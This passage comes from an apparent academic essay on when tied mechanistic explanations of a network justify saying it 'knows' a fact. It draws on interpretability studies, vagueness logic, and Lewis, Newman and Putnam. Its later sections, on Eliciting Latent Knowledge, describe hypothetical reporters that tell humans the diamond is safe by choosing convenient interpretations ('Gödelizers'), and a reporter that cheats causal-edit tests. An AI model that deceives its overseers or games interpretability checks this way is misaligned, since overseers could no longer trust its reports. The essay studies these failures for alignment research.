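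The results for language models were more extreme. In indirect object identification, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and the model must complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues tested open language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Using a non-linear transformation, they fitted an algorithm for the task perfectly to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the algorithm fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

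Linear transformations followed the largest model's progress much more closely and fit well only once it was fully trained. This seems to favour allowing only linear transformations, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. If a network encodes some facts non-linearly, the restriction would hide explanations that mention them. Geiger and colleagues discuss small recurrent networks that encode information this way, though in 2025 they knew of no non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

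Testing a transformation on new inputs is another way to rule out rival explanations. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the learned transformation failed on the new names. The theorem guarantees that a transformation exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on unseen inputs. Requiring success on new names would exclude explanations that work only for the names used in training.

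Linear transformations have a similar weakness. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, made up a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. Pythia-1b does not follow this rule, but one direction in its activations distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear transformation can combine the two directions, so that replacing a masculine subject's value along the combined direction with a feminine subject's makes a plural verb more likely. This makes the model appear to follow the false rule.

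They found a more plausible case in Llama-3.1-8b, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When people add two-digit numbers, they carry a one if the units sum to more than 9. A linear transformation appeared to isolate this carry in the model, since swapping it changed the tens digit as expected. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components might have compensated, but the result suggests that the model does not normally use this "carry" to add. An explanation containing it could therefore match others on interchange accuracy while including a step the model does not normally take. Requiring the parts an explanation names to play a role in ordinary runs would remove such explanations from T.

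### Rivals in language models

Researchers cannot list every explanation of a language model, but they can search for rival ones. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2, an early language model, for circuits that perform indirect object identification. They penalised each search for reusing connections from circuits already found. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the correct name every time. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of those that appeared in either. A set of 20 circuits had just 11 connections in common.

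Other results in the same paper, however, suggest that circuits for the task share some structure. Three connections alone gave 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, while removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. The test was also lenient, because a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. With another search method, requiring circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word raised the smallest overlap between two circuits from 6% to 34%.

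Different connections can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying a repeated sequence, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits looked different for rare and common words, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal activations between rare and common words without disrupting the task. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to use two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

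The copying circuits probably resemble the 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit, which differ in location but support the same facts. This is uncertain because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared connections between whole components, not the features inside them. Two circuits could use the same components but differ in whether a given component represents "both on" or "only a is on". How much circuits vary also depends on the unit chosen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits built from whole components stay much the same across examples of a task but are not specific to it, whereas circuits built from individual neurons are specific to the task but vary between examples.

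Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of a small group of neurons in larger models. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new cases.

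Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that neurons can affect an answer without representing any fact in it. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, whereas replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The answer depended on the neurons being active, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

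### What tiny networks can show about large ones

Because one counterexample refutes a guarantee, the XOR networks establish that neither a circuit error of 0 nor an interchange accuracy of 1 guarantees a unique explanation in networks of any size. They do not show how many rival explanations a large network has, or whether those explanations differ on anything important.

Two bits have only four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible yes-or-no facts about them, and a neuron can easily match one by accident. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible facts, so an accidental match with any particular fact is far less likely. But a larger network also has many more places where a match could occur, since ten thousand neurons have about 10³⁰¹⁰ subsets. Either effect could dominate in a language model.

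Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209. If the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the full network has at least 3,209. These circuits come without interpretations, so we cannot tell from them which facts the rival explanations would support.

Searching a large network can turn up more explanations but cannot show that none are missing. *Position* (2026) notes that researchers who copy activations between runs commonly assume, without saying so, that the components they name account for all the causal pathways. If explanations are missing, the every-explanation rule may attribute too much knowledge to the network and the any-explanation rule may attribute too little, as would happen with a smaller tolerance.

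## Attributing knowledge only when all tied explanations support it

Suppose a search has produced three explanations of the diamond predictor, and no better one exists. The table gives each one's interchange accuracy and its verdict on three facts during the robbery:

| Explanation | Score | The camera is on | Someone entered the vault | Someone swapped the diamond |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 0.97 | supports | supports | supports |
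| e₂ | 0.96 | supports | supports | silent |
| e₃ | 0.93 | supports | denies | silent |

To apply the every-explanation rule, we choose a tolerance δ and keep the explanations that score within δ of the best. For each fact, we check whether every remaining explanation has a part that represents the fact and whether that part indicates that the fact holds on this input. We can stop at the first explanation that has no such part or whose part indicates that the fact does not hold.

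With a tolerance of 0, only e₁ remains, and the predictor counts as knowing all three facts. A tolerance of 0.02 also includes e₂, and the predictor no longer counts as knowing about the swap. A tolerance of 0.05 includes e₃ as well, and the predictor counts as knowing only that the camera is on.

### What follows from requiring agreement

Let A(e, x) be the set of facts that explanation e supports on input x. The rule attributes whatever these sets have in common:

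A∀(x) = ⋂ { A(e, x) : e ∈ T }, provided T ≠ ∅

Every attributed fact is therefore in A(e, x) for each tied explanation e. If at least one tied explanation is consistent, meaning that all the facts it supports could hold together, then the attributed facts are consistent too. Likewise, if at least one tied explanation supports only facts that hold, then every attributed fact holds, even if nobody can tell which explanation that is.

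If all tied explanations support p and all support q, they all support "p and q" only if an explanation that supports two facts also supports their conjunction. The strict definition of support doesn't guarantee this, because an explanation might have one part for the door being open and another for the guard being absent, but none for the combination. If we stipulate that supporting both facts is enough, then under this rule a predictor that knows two facts also knows their conjunction.

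The rule gives less intuitive results for disjunctions. Suppose e₁ ties with a new explanation, e₄, which has no part for a swap but supports the claim that someone fed the camera a recording. If supporting one half of "a swap or a recording" counts as supporting the whole, both explanations support it, so the predictor knows that one or the other happened without knowing which. A detective can likewise know that the butler or the cook did it, but the detective is undecided between them. Here, e₁ and e₄ each describe a predictor with a definite view of what happened, and it is the people explaining the predictor who are undecided about which view it has.

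Adding a rival to T can leave the attributed facts as they were or remove some, but it can't add any:

∅ ≠ T ⊆ T′ ⇒ A∀(x) under T′ ⊆ A∀(x) under T

This assumes that the new explanation doesn't raise the best score. If it does, older explanations may fall outside the tolerance, and facts they had ruled out may be attributed again. When the best score is already perfect, no new explanation can raise it, so one perfect explanation that doesn't support a fact is enough to rule out attributing it, but any attribution remains provisional until the search is complete.

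The clause T ≠ ∅ excludes the vacuous case, in which a predictor with no explanation would count as knowing every fact. But if T is defined by a tolerance measured from the best score, it always includes the best available explanation, however bad. If that explanation scored 0.40, T would still contain it, and the rule would attribute whatever it supported. The definition of T therefore also needs a minimum score, so that T is empty when nothing explains the behaviour adequately.

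### Vague words and conflicting defaults

Logicians have long used the same device for vague words. Bas van Fraassen devised supervaluations in 1966 to deal with names that refer to nothing, and Kit Fine applied them to vagueness in 1975. For example, the word "tall" has no fixed cut-off, but some cut-offs are acceptable, say those between 178 and 185 centimetres for a man. A sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So "he is tall" is true of a man of 190 centimetres, but neither true nor false of a man of 181. "He is tall or he is not tall" is still true of the second man, because it is true on every acceptable cut-off.

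The every-explanation rule needs the same three verdicts. The tied explanations may all support the diamond's being gone, all support its being in place, or do neither. In the third case, it would be a mistake to report only that the predictor knows of no theft. The comparison fails, though, when an explanation has no part that represents the diamond. Every cut-off classifies every man, but such an explanation doesn't even support "the diamond is gone or it is not gone".

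Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, handles rules that apply unless something blocks them. In the standard example, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Using either rule blocks the other, so there are two possible sets of conclusions, which Reiter called extensions. Sceptical inference accepts only what every extension contains, so it accepts that Nixon was a Quaker but leaves open whether he was a pacifist.

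The vacuous case also arises here, for example when the only rule is to conclude that the shop is closed if nothing rules out that it is open. Drawing that conclusion blocks the rule that justified it, but the rule still requires the conclusion if it has not been drawn. No extension therefore exists, so every conclusion trivially counts as being in every extension.

In 2002, John Horty raised a subtler problem about conclusions that every extension supports, but through conflicting arguments. In his example, a man's parents have half a million dollars each. Two equally reliable informants give him opposite reports. One says that his father will leave him his money and his mother won't, and the other says the reverse. If either report is true, the man will inherit half a million dollars. Horty doubted that he should rely on this conclusion, for example by putting down a deposit on a yacht,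 because each report is a reason to distrust the other.

The disjunction "a swap or a recording" has the same weakness. If either e₁ or e₄ is right, someone interfered. But they can tie without either being right, since both may fit the evidence by accident. Agreement is more reassuring when the explanations imply the fact in the same way.

### How Lewis changed his mind about ties

The philosopher David Lewis first dealt with ties by accepting only what all the tied candidates share, though he later gave this up. He held that a regularity is a law of nature if it belongs to the best system, the set of truths about the world that best combines simplicity with strength, or informativeness. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), he required a law to appear in every system that tied for best. He kept this requirement in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), where a law is any regularity in the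 ideal system or, "in case of ties, in every ideal system".

Lewis had dropped the parenthesis by 1994, when "Humean Supervenience Debugged" defined a law simply as a theorem of the best system. Loew and Jaag, in *What Humeans should say about tied best systems*, quote his reason, which was that keeping only what the tied systems share "could leave us with next to no laws".

This looks like an odd reason for the change, because requiring a unique best system leaves no laws when there is a tie. But Lewis had stopped trying to give a rule for ties. He conceded that if two very different systems tied, nothing would deserve the name of law very well. He saw no reason to think this ever happens, though, and he thought that if nature is kind, one system is far ahead of the rest.

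Applied to knowledge, Lewis's change of view about laws amounts to returning from the every-explanation rule to a definition that requires the best explanation to be unique. His optimism about avoiding ties doesn't carry over to neural networks, since Méloux and colleagues found ties in nearly every small network they searched. Ties are still disputed in the case of laws too, and *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds* (2025) lists the question of what to say about them among the standing complaints against his account.

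Loew and Jaag discuss a thought experiment by Ned Hall that shows how much the overlap can leave out. Physicists have narrowed the possible laws down to two theories, Safe and Sorry, which are equally simple and agree about everything that ever happens. If the physicists ran a certain experiment in a powerful particle collider, it would go smoothly according to Safe but set off a second Big Bang according to Sorry. They never run it. The laws common to both theories imply neither outcome, although most physicists would assume that one of the two theories is true. Hall thinks that in such a case it is indeterminate what the laws are, which resembles the middle verdict for a man of 181 centimetres.

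In a second version, the experiment is harmless but expensive. Hall argues that a follower of Lewis would have no reason to pay for it, because anyone who knows about the tie already knows everything there is to know about the laws. Loew and Jaag reply that the experiment would break the tie, and so produce laws that explain more than the overlap does.

Researchers studying a network have the same reason to experiment, and their experiments usually cost much less. If two explanations disagree about what a certain swap of activations would do, researchers can carry out the swap. More measurements also help with near ties. With 1,000 random swaps, the standard error on a score of 0.97 is about 0.005, which is too large to separate e₁ from e₂ with confidence, but with 100,000 swaps it falls to about 0.0005. That could justify a tolerance well below 0.01, which would exclude e₂, and the predictor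 would again count as knowing the swap. Since the extra measurements don't change what the predictor knows, it is better to define knowledge by the true scores and treat any verdict from estimated scores as an estimate.

### Ties as a kind of ambiguity

The every-explanation rule fits the word "unambiguously" in the goal that Christiano and colleagues set for truthful reporting. If the reporter says the diamond is safe while every tied explanation supports its being gone, nobody can defend that answer by pointing to an equally good explanation of the predictor, as they could if the explanations were split. Christiano and colleagues are content to leave split cases open. They would consider it promising progress if people sometimes suspected a method of a mistake but never caught it in a definite one.

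Christiano and colleagues' examples of ambiguity, however, involve unclear questions. In one, an AI system understands that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it believe in miasma, a kind of bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the people ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer as proof of failure, because the idea of miasma is too loose to give the question a clear answer. Whether the diamond is in the vault is a clear question, and the uncertainty is about which explanation of the predictor to believe.

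When they do mention rival interpretations of a model, they expect evaluators to choose between them by checking whether interpretations of different parts of the model fit together, and by judging which interpretation is less likely to include concepts made up because people were looking for them. So treating ties as ambiguity goes beyond what they propose. It seems reasonable when the aim is to prove that a training method leaves some of the model's knowledge hidden, since the proof should not depend on which of two equally good explanations the evaluator prefers. It is less reassuring for the owner of the diamond, because knowledge could still be hidden even when this standard doesn't prove it.

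### How one rival can erase knowledge

When all tied explanations must support an attribution of knowledge, any one of them can block it, even one that explains nothing. If explanations are scored only by how well they preserve the network's performance, the empty causal-scrubbing explanation, which permits no replacements, is among the tied explanations at any tolerance. The rule then attributes no knowledge to any network.

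A less trivial rival can block the attribution of one particular piece of knowledge. We can build one by replacing the part of e₁ that represents the swap with a table of the values that part passes on for each tested input. The new explanation gives the same outputs on those inputs, but nothing in it represents a swap. A score that penalises length would penalise the table more heavily the more inputs it covers, but a score based only on matching the network's outputs would leave the two explanations tied. Anyone who wanted to clear the predictor of knowing about the theft could therefore build such a table on purpose. Contrived special cases cause a related problem in anomaly detection.

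Van Fraassen, who invented supervaluations, raised a similar objection to Lewis in *Laws and Symmetry*. He imagined that nearly all the best theories of the world contain the equation for radioactive decay as a theorem, but that one of them, through a clever logical trick, treats it as an isolated fact and explains Geiger counter readings from quite different principles. Under Lewis's rule for ties, the equation is then not a law. Van Fraassen thought that nobody who took laws seriously would accept this. They would reply that the odd theory only appears to explain the readings.

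He also argued that the overlap may explain much less than any of the theories that share it. If each theory balances explanation against other virtues in its own way, what they have in common may be a poor explanation of anything. The facts shared by all explanations of a predictor could likewise fail to account for its predictions, even though each explanation accounts for them well.

The more explanations are tied, the greater the risk that at least one fails to support a given fact. Suppose each has an independent 99% chance of supporting it. The chance that all of them do is 90% with ten explanations, 37% with a hundred, and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand. Real tied explanations are not independent, and those that translate into one another support the same facts, so requiring all 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit to agree does not reduce what the network is said to know.

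How much remains therefore depends on what the rivals have in common. Michael Tooley imagined a world with ten kinds of particle, which can interact in 55 pairings. Physicists there have found laws for 54 of them, and the remaining pair never meets. If the best systems differ only about that pair, they still share 54 laws. Tied explanations of a predictor could likewise differ only on a harmless point, or they could disagree about the theft.

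### Stricter standards, silence and coarser facts

One way to defend the rule is to keep bad explanations out of T. Under the stricter standard that Méloux and colleagues suggested, e₂ would qualify only with a justification for ignoring the activations that are interpreted as a swap in e₁. But a standard can be so strict that no explanation meets it, and nobody has produced a complete explanation of a large network. T would then be empty, and under the existence clause no fact would be attributed to the network. The rule is therefore useful only if the standard is strict enough to exclude contrived rivals, which would otherwise block every attribution, but loose enough for some explanation to meet it.

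Lewis needed a filter of this kind too. For any system, however complicated, one can invent a predicate F that applies only to things in worlds where the system holds, and then state the whole system as "everything is F". Lewis therefore allowed the axioms to mention only perfectly natural properties, the ones that mark real similarities between things. Van Fraassen objected that the only evidence that a predicate is natural would be its appearance in a successful theory, and that this evidence could be very weak. For example, if 1% of all predicates are natural and 2% of those in successful theories are, then appearing in a successful theory raises the probability that a predicate is natural only from 1% to 2%.

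The objection has less force against a filter on explanations of networks, because one can test whether a network's ordinary runs depend on a feature by removing it, whatever the score of the explanation that mentions it. But one can't reject an explanation because it fails to support the theft, since the rule would then return whatever its user already believed.

Another reply is to ignore silence, so that only denial counts against a fact. Let D(f, p, x) mean that f has a part that stands for p and indicates that p does not hold on x. The revised rule is

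K_D(p, x) ⇔ ∃e ∈ T : S(e, p, x) ∧ ¬∃f ∈ T : D(f, p, x)

Explanations that name no facts no longer block attributions of knowledge. With a tolerance of 0.02, the predictor in the table again knows about the swap, because e₁ supports it and e₂ neither supports nor contradicts it. At 0.05, oddly, the predictor knows that someone swapped the diamond but not that anyone entered the vault, because e₃ contradicts the entry and has no part for the swap.

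One could repair this by counting support for anything incompatible with p as a denial of p. If nobody could have swapped the diamond without going in, e₃ then blocks both facts. But comparing facts two at a time doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose the vault holds at most two people, and three tied explanations each place a different person inside: Ann, Bob or Carol. No two of these claims conflict, so the revised rule attributes all three, although they can't all be true. The original rule would have attributed none of them. The revised rule also no longer guarantees that a new rival can only remove knowledge, since a rival can now add a fact by supporting it if no other tied explanation denies it.

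The case for ignoring silence also gets weaker as the standard for entering T gets stricter. An explanation that isn't meant to be complete may leave out the diamond even if the network represents it. But if an explanation has to account for every state of the network and still has no part for the swap, that omission is good evidence that the network doesn't represent a swap.

The remaining reply is to ask about less specific facts. The rival explanations e₁ and e₄ differ on whether a robber used a fake diamond or a recording, but in both, someone interfered. That may be all the owner needs to know. As Christiano and colleagues point out, people who learn that the footage doesn't show what is really happening can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

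This reply works only if we relax the requirement that an explanation contain a part for the fact itself. Allowing even just conjunctions and disjunctions relaxes it too much, because an explanation with parts for two input bits, both on, would then support "both are on", "both are on or both are off", and eventually every fact that the inputs settle. Choosing a short list of coarse facts before looking at the explanations avoids this problem.

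A coarser fact that all tied explanations support can still omit the distinction that mattered. Suppose one explanation reads a group of activations as the diamond's presence, another reads it as the viewer's belief that the diamond is present, and the group is active during a robbery that fools the viewer. Both explanations support the claim that the diamond is there or a viewer would think so, which is true whether or not the robber has taken the diamond.

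## Attributing knowledge when any one of the tied explanations supports it

Under the any-explanation rule, the predictor knows a fact if at least one explanation in T supports it. In the robbery example, e₁ supports the camera being on, the entry and the swap, so the predictor knows all three facts whether the tolerance is 0 or 0.02. At a tolerance of 0.05, T also includes e₃, which denies the entry. If denying a fact amounts to supporting its negation, the predictor then knows both that someone entered the vault and that nobody did.

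The attributed facts are the union of the sets A(e, x):

A∃(x) = ⋃ { A(e, x) : e ∈ T }

A new rival can therefore add facts but can't remove any:

T ⊆ T′ ⇒ A∃(x) under T ⊆ A∃(x) under T′

Researchers can stop searching at the first explanation that supports the fact, because explanations found later won't overturn the attribution unless they raise the best score and push older ones out of T. Failing to find a supporting explanation proves little until the search is complete. With a large network, researchers could therefore show that it knows something but hardly ever that it doesn't, which is the reverse of what they could show under the every-explanation rule.

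### Why attributions don't combine

Two attributed facts may come from different explanations. If e₁ ties with e₄, the explanation in which someone fed the camera a recording, the predictor knows that someone swapped the diamond and knows that someone played a recording. It doesn't know that both happened, because neither explanation supports both.

Ordinary reasoning from two premises can fail for the same reason. Suppose someone entered the vault according to e₅, nobody did according to e₆, and the alarm stayed silent according to both. Logicians usually count "if someone entered, the alarm rang" as true whenever nobody entered, so e₆ supports it. The predictor then knows both that someone entered and that if someone entered, the alarm rang. But it doesn't know that the alarm rang, because no explanation supports that claim.

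Under this rule, a predictor that knows a fact also knows whatever follows from that fact alone, provided that each explanation supports the consequences of every fact it supports. The rule also handles disjunctions better than the every-explanation rule does. If an explanation supports "a swap or a recording" only by supporting one of the two, the predictor can't know the disjunction without knowing at least one half.

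Philosophers generally hold that nobody can know something false. So when the rule attributes knowledge of both an entry and its absence, at least one of the two can't be knowledge in the ordinary sense. At most, the predictor has a representation indicating that the false claim is true, and whether it has one depends on whether the explanation is right.

### Subvaluation and credulous inference

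Logicians have also studied this pattern in vague words. Under subvaluationism, which Dominic Hyde applied to vagueness in 1997, a sentence is true if it is true on at least one acceptable cut-off. If the acceptable cut-offs for "tall" lie between 178 and 185 centimetres, "he is tall" and "he is not tall" are both true of a man of 181 centimetres. "He is tall and he is not tall" is still untrue, because no single cut-off makes it true. In classical logic, a sentence and its negation together imply every sentence, but Cobreros (2013) shows in *Vagueness* that this inference fails under subvaluationism. Similarly, a predictor that counts as knowing both that someone entered and that nobody did doesn't thereby count as knowing every other fact.

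Subvaluationism mirrors supervaluationism, because a sentence is true on some cut-off exactly when its negation is not true on every cut-off. The matching formula for the two rules would be

K∃(p, x) ⇔ ¬K∀(¬p, x)

This equivalence holds if every tied explanation supports exactly one of p and its negation. If none of them supports either, the left side is false and the right side is true.

Subvaluationists can't always combine true premises into a valid argument, as the sorites paradox shows. A man of 190 centimetres is tall, and it seems that if a man of some height is tall, so is a man one centimetre shorter. Forty such steps lead to the conclusion that a man of 150 centimetres is tall. For a subvaluationist, every step is true, because each one fails on at most one cut-off, but the steps can't be combined to reach the conclusion. Cobreros reports Hyde's diagnosis that if vagueness is a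 kind of ambiguity, the argument equivocates. The argument about the alarm also equivocates, because it takes one premise from e₅ and the other from e₆.

Odrowąż-Sypniewska (1999), in *Heaps and Gluts*, finds this solution unsatisfactory and argues that subvaluationism shares the main shortcomings of supervaluationism. *The prospects of a paraconsistent response to vagueness* defends subvaluationism as no more radical than supervaluationism, but judges the two equally objectionable. So the contradictions alone are a weak reason to prefer the every-explanation rule, which also has awkward results.

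In default logic, a credulous reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one extension, including both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he wasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes credulous inference as a way to survey the possible conclusions before choosing among them, and sceptical inference as suited to deciding what to believe. A credulous reasoner must also be careful about reusing conclusions, because adding one to the given facts can create new extensions that support new conclusions.

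One could treat the any-explanation rule as a survey of this kind and label each attribution with its source, as in "according to e₁, the predictor knows that someone entered". The labels remove the contradiction, but they leave only a list of what each explanation supports, without settling what the predictor knows.

A network might really hold contradictory views, as people do. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. A predictor could likewise keep two conflicting estimates of where the diamond is and use them for different purposes, and a good explanation of it would include both. The conflict between e₁ and e₃ is different because each describes a predictor with a single view about the entry.

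### When leaving a fact out proves nothing

The rule is most convincing when the other tied explanations omit a fact without contradicting it. In the hand-built XOR network, neuron s is on exactly when both input bits are on. Switching s off on such an input changes the output from 0 to 1, so the network both computes and uses the fact that both bits are on. Account 1 includes s, and account 2 fits perfectly without it. This omission is no evidence that s is idle, but under the every-explanation rule it would mean that the network doesn't know that both bits are on.

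Explanatory pluralism, the view that one event can have several correct explanations, supports the same conclusion. An engineer may explain a bridge's collapse by a crack in a girder, while an official inquiry explains it by a cancelled inspection. Both can be right, even though each leaves out what the other mentions. But pluralism does not imply that two inquiries can both be right if they disagree about whether the inspection took place. It is therefore a reason not to count an explanation's omissions against an attribution, as in the revised rule K_D, but not a reason to accept an attribution that another equally good explanation contradicts.

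Merging two accounts tests whether they are compatible. Accounts 1 and 2 merge into the longer account of all five XOR neurons. If that account belongs to T, a single account in T combines what the two originals contribute, so conjunctions of their contributions can be attributed too. No consistent account can merge e₁ with e₃. A score that penalises length may exclude a merged account even though both of its halves are right, so merging requires some allowance for the extra parts.

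### How to make almost any claim true of almost any system

This assumes that a "fully adequate" account is hard to find. An old objection in the philosophy of science shows how easy it is to find an account that merely fits. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that science reveals only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that knowing only this structure is hardly any knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* sets out his argument.

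1. Suppose a theory claims only that some relation arranges three unobserved things in an order, with one first, one second and one last.
2. Take any three things, such as a spoon, the Moon and a teapot, and pair them with the three positions.
3. Define a relation as the set of pairs (spoon, Moon), (Moon, teapot) and (spoon, teapot).
4. If a relation is nothing more than a set of pairs, this relation exists, and it has the required structure.
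5. The theory is therefore true of any three things, and all that remains to discover is whether there are enough of them.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended the argument in 1985 to theories that also make observable predictions. If such a theory is consistent, all its predictions are true, and the world contains the right number of objects, then relations with the required structure must exist. Claiming that they exist therefore adds almost nothing to the predictions.

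The same construction works on a network. Suppose its activations form a different pattern on each of eight inputs. For any fact that holds on four of those inputs, we can collect the four corresponding patterns into a set. The network property "the current pattern belongs to this set" then matches the fact on all eight inputs.

Such a set needn't play any part in producing the output, but one can write an algorithm that appears to give it one. Let y be the correct output and p any fact that the inputs settle. The algorithm computes y and p side by side and then combines them:

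output = (y ∧ p) ∨ (y ∧ ¬p)

The result is y whatever the value of p. If researchers accept every reversible mapping, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies to this padded algorithm too, so T contains an explanation with a part for p. The any-explanation rule can then attribute to the network every claim that is true of an input and, if people can freely relabel the parts, every claim that is false. The every-explanation rule would attribute nothing, because T also contains algorithms with no part for p.

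The force of Newman's objection depends on what may be reinterpreted. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell. If every non-logical term may stand for anything, our knowledge reduces to the number of objects, but if our knowledge singles out one particular structure of relations, it is far from trivial. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell could escape the objection because he held that we perceive some relations, which we cannot then redefine. Similarly, people who study a network know what its inputs and outputs are and which neuron connects to which, so only the meaning of the parts in between remains open to reinterpretation.

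### Putnam's argument

Starting in 1976, Hilary Putnam used a related argument against the view that truth is a correspondence between our words and a world independent of us. Suppose we reinterpret "the diamond" as referring to the camera and "the camera" as referring to the diamond. We also reinterpret "is on the pedestal" so that it applies to the camera exactly when the diamond is on the pedestal, and to the diamond exactly when the camera is. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is now a claim about the camera, but it is true in the same circumstances as before. If we adjust every other word to match, no sentence changes its truth value.

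Another version starts from a theory that passes every test we could devise. If the theory is consistent, it must have a model, a collection of objects of which all its sentences are true. If the world contains the right number of things, we can pair them with the objects in the model and so make the theory true of the world. According to Khlentzos (2025), in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, anyone who objects that this is not the intended interpretation has to say what an intended model must satisfy beyond every observational and theoretical constraint we can think of.

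An obvious answer is that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that "cause" is another word that needs an interpretation. Button (2013) stresses in *The Limits of Realism* that Putnam thought it absurd to conclude that words have no definite meaning, and used that absurdity to discredit the kind of realism that led to the conclusion.

This last move is weaker against explanations of networks, because Putnam questioned our whole language at once, whereas researchers who interpret a predictor keep their own language fixed. They know what it means to switch a neuron off, and they can observe what happens when they do. But a contrived mapping may also pass such causal tests.

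### A reporter that interprets the network to suit its teacher

A post on the Alignment Forum applies this idea to latent knowledge by treating a reporter as a dictionary that links words such as "diamond" to things inside the predictor. Training searches for a dictionary under which the human teacher's answers are true. The intended dictionary links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds, but a scrambled one might link it to the representation of eggs and fit the teacher's answers just as well.

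More training data and a penalty for complexity would rule out many scrambled dictionaries. The main worry in the post is a reporter that generalises to new questions. It first works out what the teacher would say, then builds an interpretation of the predictor that makes this answer true. The post calls such reporters "Gödelizers", after Kurt Gödel's proof that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. In the robbery, the teacher sees the fake and would say that the diamond is safe. The Gödelizer finds a reading of the activations that makes this true, and reports that the diamond is safe. It never misreports what its dictionary implies, so it is honest in a narrow sense. It may use a different dictionary for each question.

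The post concedes that Gödelizers sound contrived, since a reporter that can already predict the teacher doesn't need a dictionary. It suggests that training might produce the ability to build suitable interpretations without an explicit model of the teacher, but leaves this as a research question. Gödel's theorem doesn't answer it, because the theorem guarantees that a model exists, but not that one can be made from a particular network's activations. Under the any-explanation rule, however, if such a dictionary exists and fit is the only standard for entering T, the predictor counts as knowing that the diamond is safe, whether or not training would ever produce the dictionary.

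### Which interpretations to allow

Limiting the complexity of mappings removes most of the contrived ones. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ mappings that take at most k bits to write down, while n test inputs allow 2ⁿ yes-or-no facts. The share of those facts that any permitted mapping could match perfectly is therefore less than

2ᵏ⁺¹ / 2ⁿ = 2ᵏ⁺¹⁻ⁿ

With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 100 bits, the chance that any mapping matches a fact chosen in advance by accident is less than 1 in 2⁸⁹⁹. But researchers use longer mappings. A direction in a layer of 4,096 neurons, with 8 bits for each coefficient, takes 32,768 bits, so the calculation gives no assurance unless there are more than 32,768 test inputs. A limit on length also does not favour the intended meaning, because a mapping that reads off what a viewer would believe may well be shorter than one that reads off where the diamond is.

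Causal tests are stricter tests of an interpretation. Abram Demski, in *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), considers the idea that a model represents a hurricane if changes inside the model have the same consequences as the matching changes in a real hurricane. For example, raising the air pressure at one point in a simulation should alter the simulated storm as it would alter a real one. Demski points out that reasoning often breaks this match. A predictor that infers an intruder from wet footprints computes the effect before the cause, so changing its representation of the intruder may not change its representation of the footprints, even though the intruder made them.

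Demski next proposes that the reporter supply edits as well as answers. For any question, it must show how to modify the predictor so that the predictor reasons as if the answer were different, and the reporter's other answers must then change in a plausible way. He also found that the reporter could cheat by writing the requested change in one part of the predictor, reading it back, and answering from its model of a human. He observes that a reporter that always consulted the same place would look suspicious. A test on ordinary runs would expose this reporter, because the predictor doesn't use that part when nobody is editing it.

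Lewis replied to Putnam that the world itself favours some interpretations, namely those on which words pick out natural properties. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi answered Newman with a similar appeal to naturalness and causal significance. Demopoulos objected that a theory can make significant claims about unnatural relations too, and Button lists "natural" and "causal" among the words that metaphysicians use as if they were spells. In a network, one can give "natural" at least some content, for example by requiring a mapping to treat two activation patterns alike whenever all later layers do. A set of patterns gathered only to match some fact would usually fail this requirement. The requirement could also exclude a fact that the network computes but never uses, though the case for the any-explanation rule only concerned facts that the network does use.

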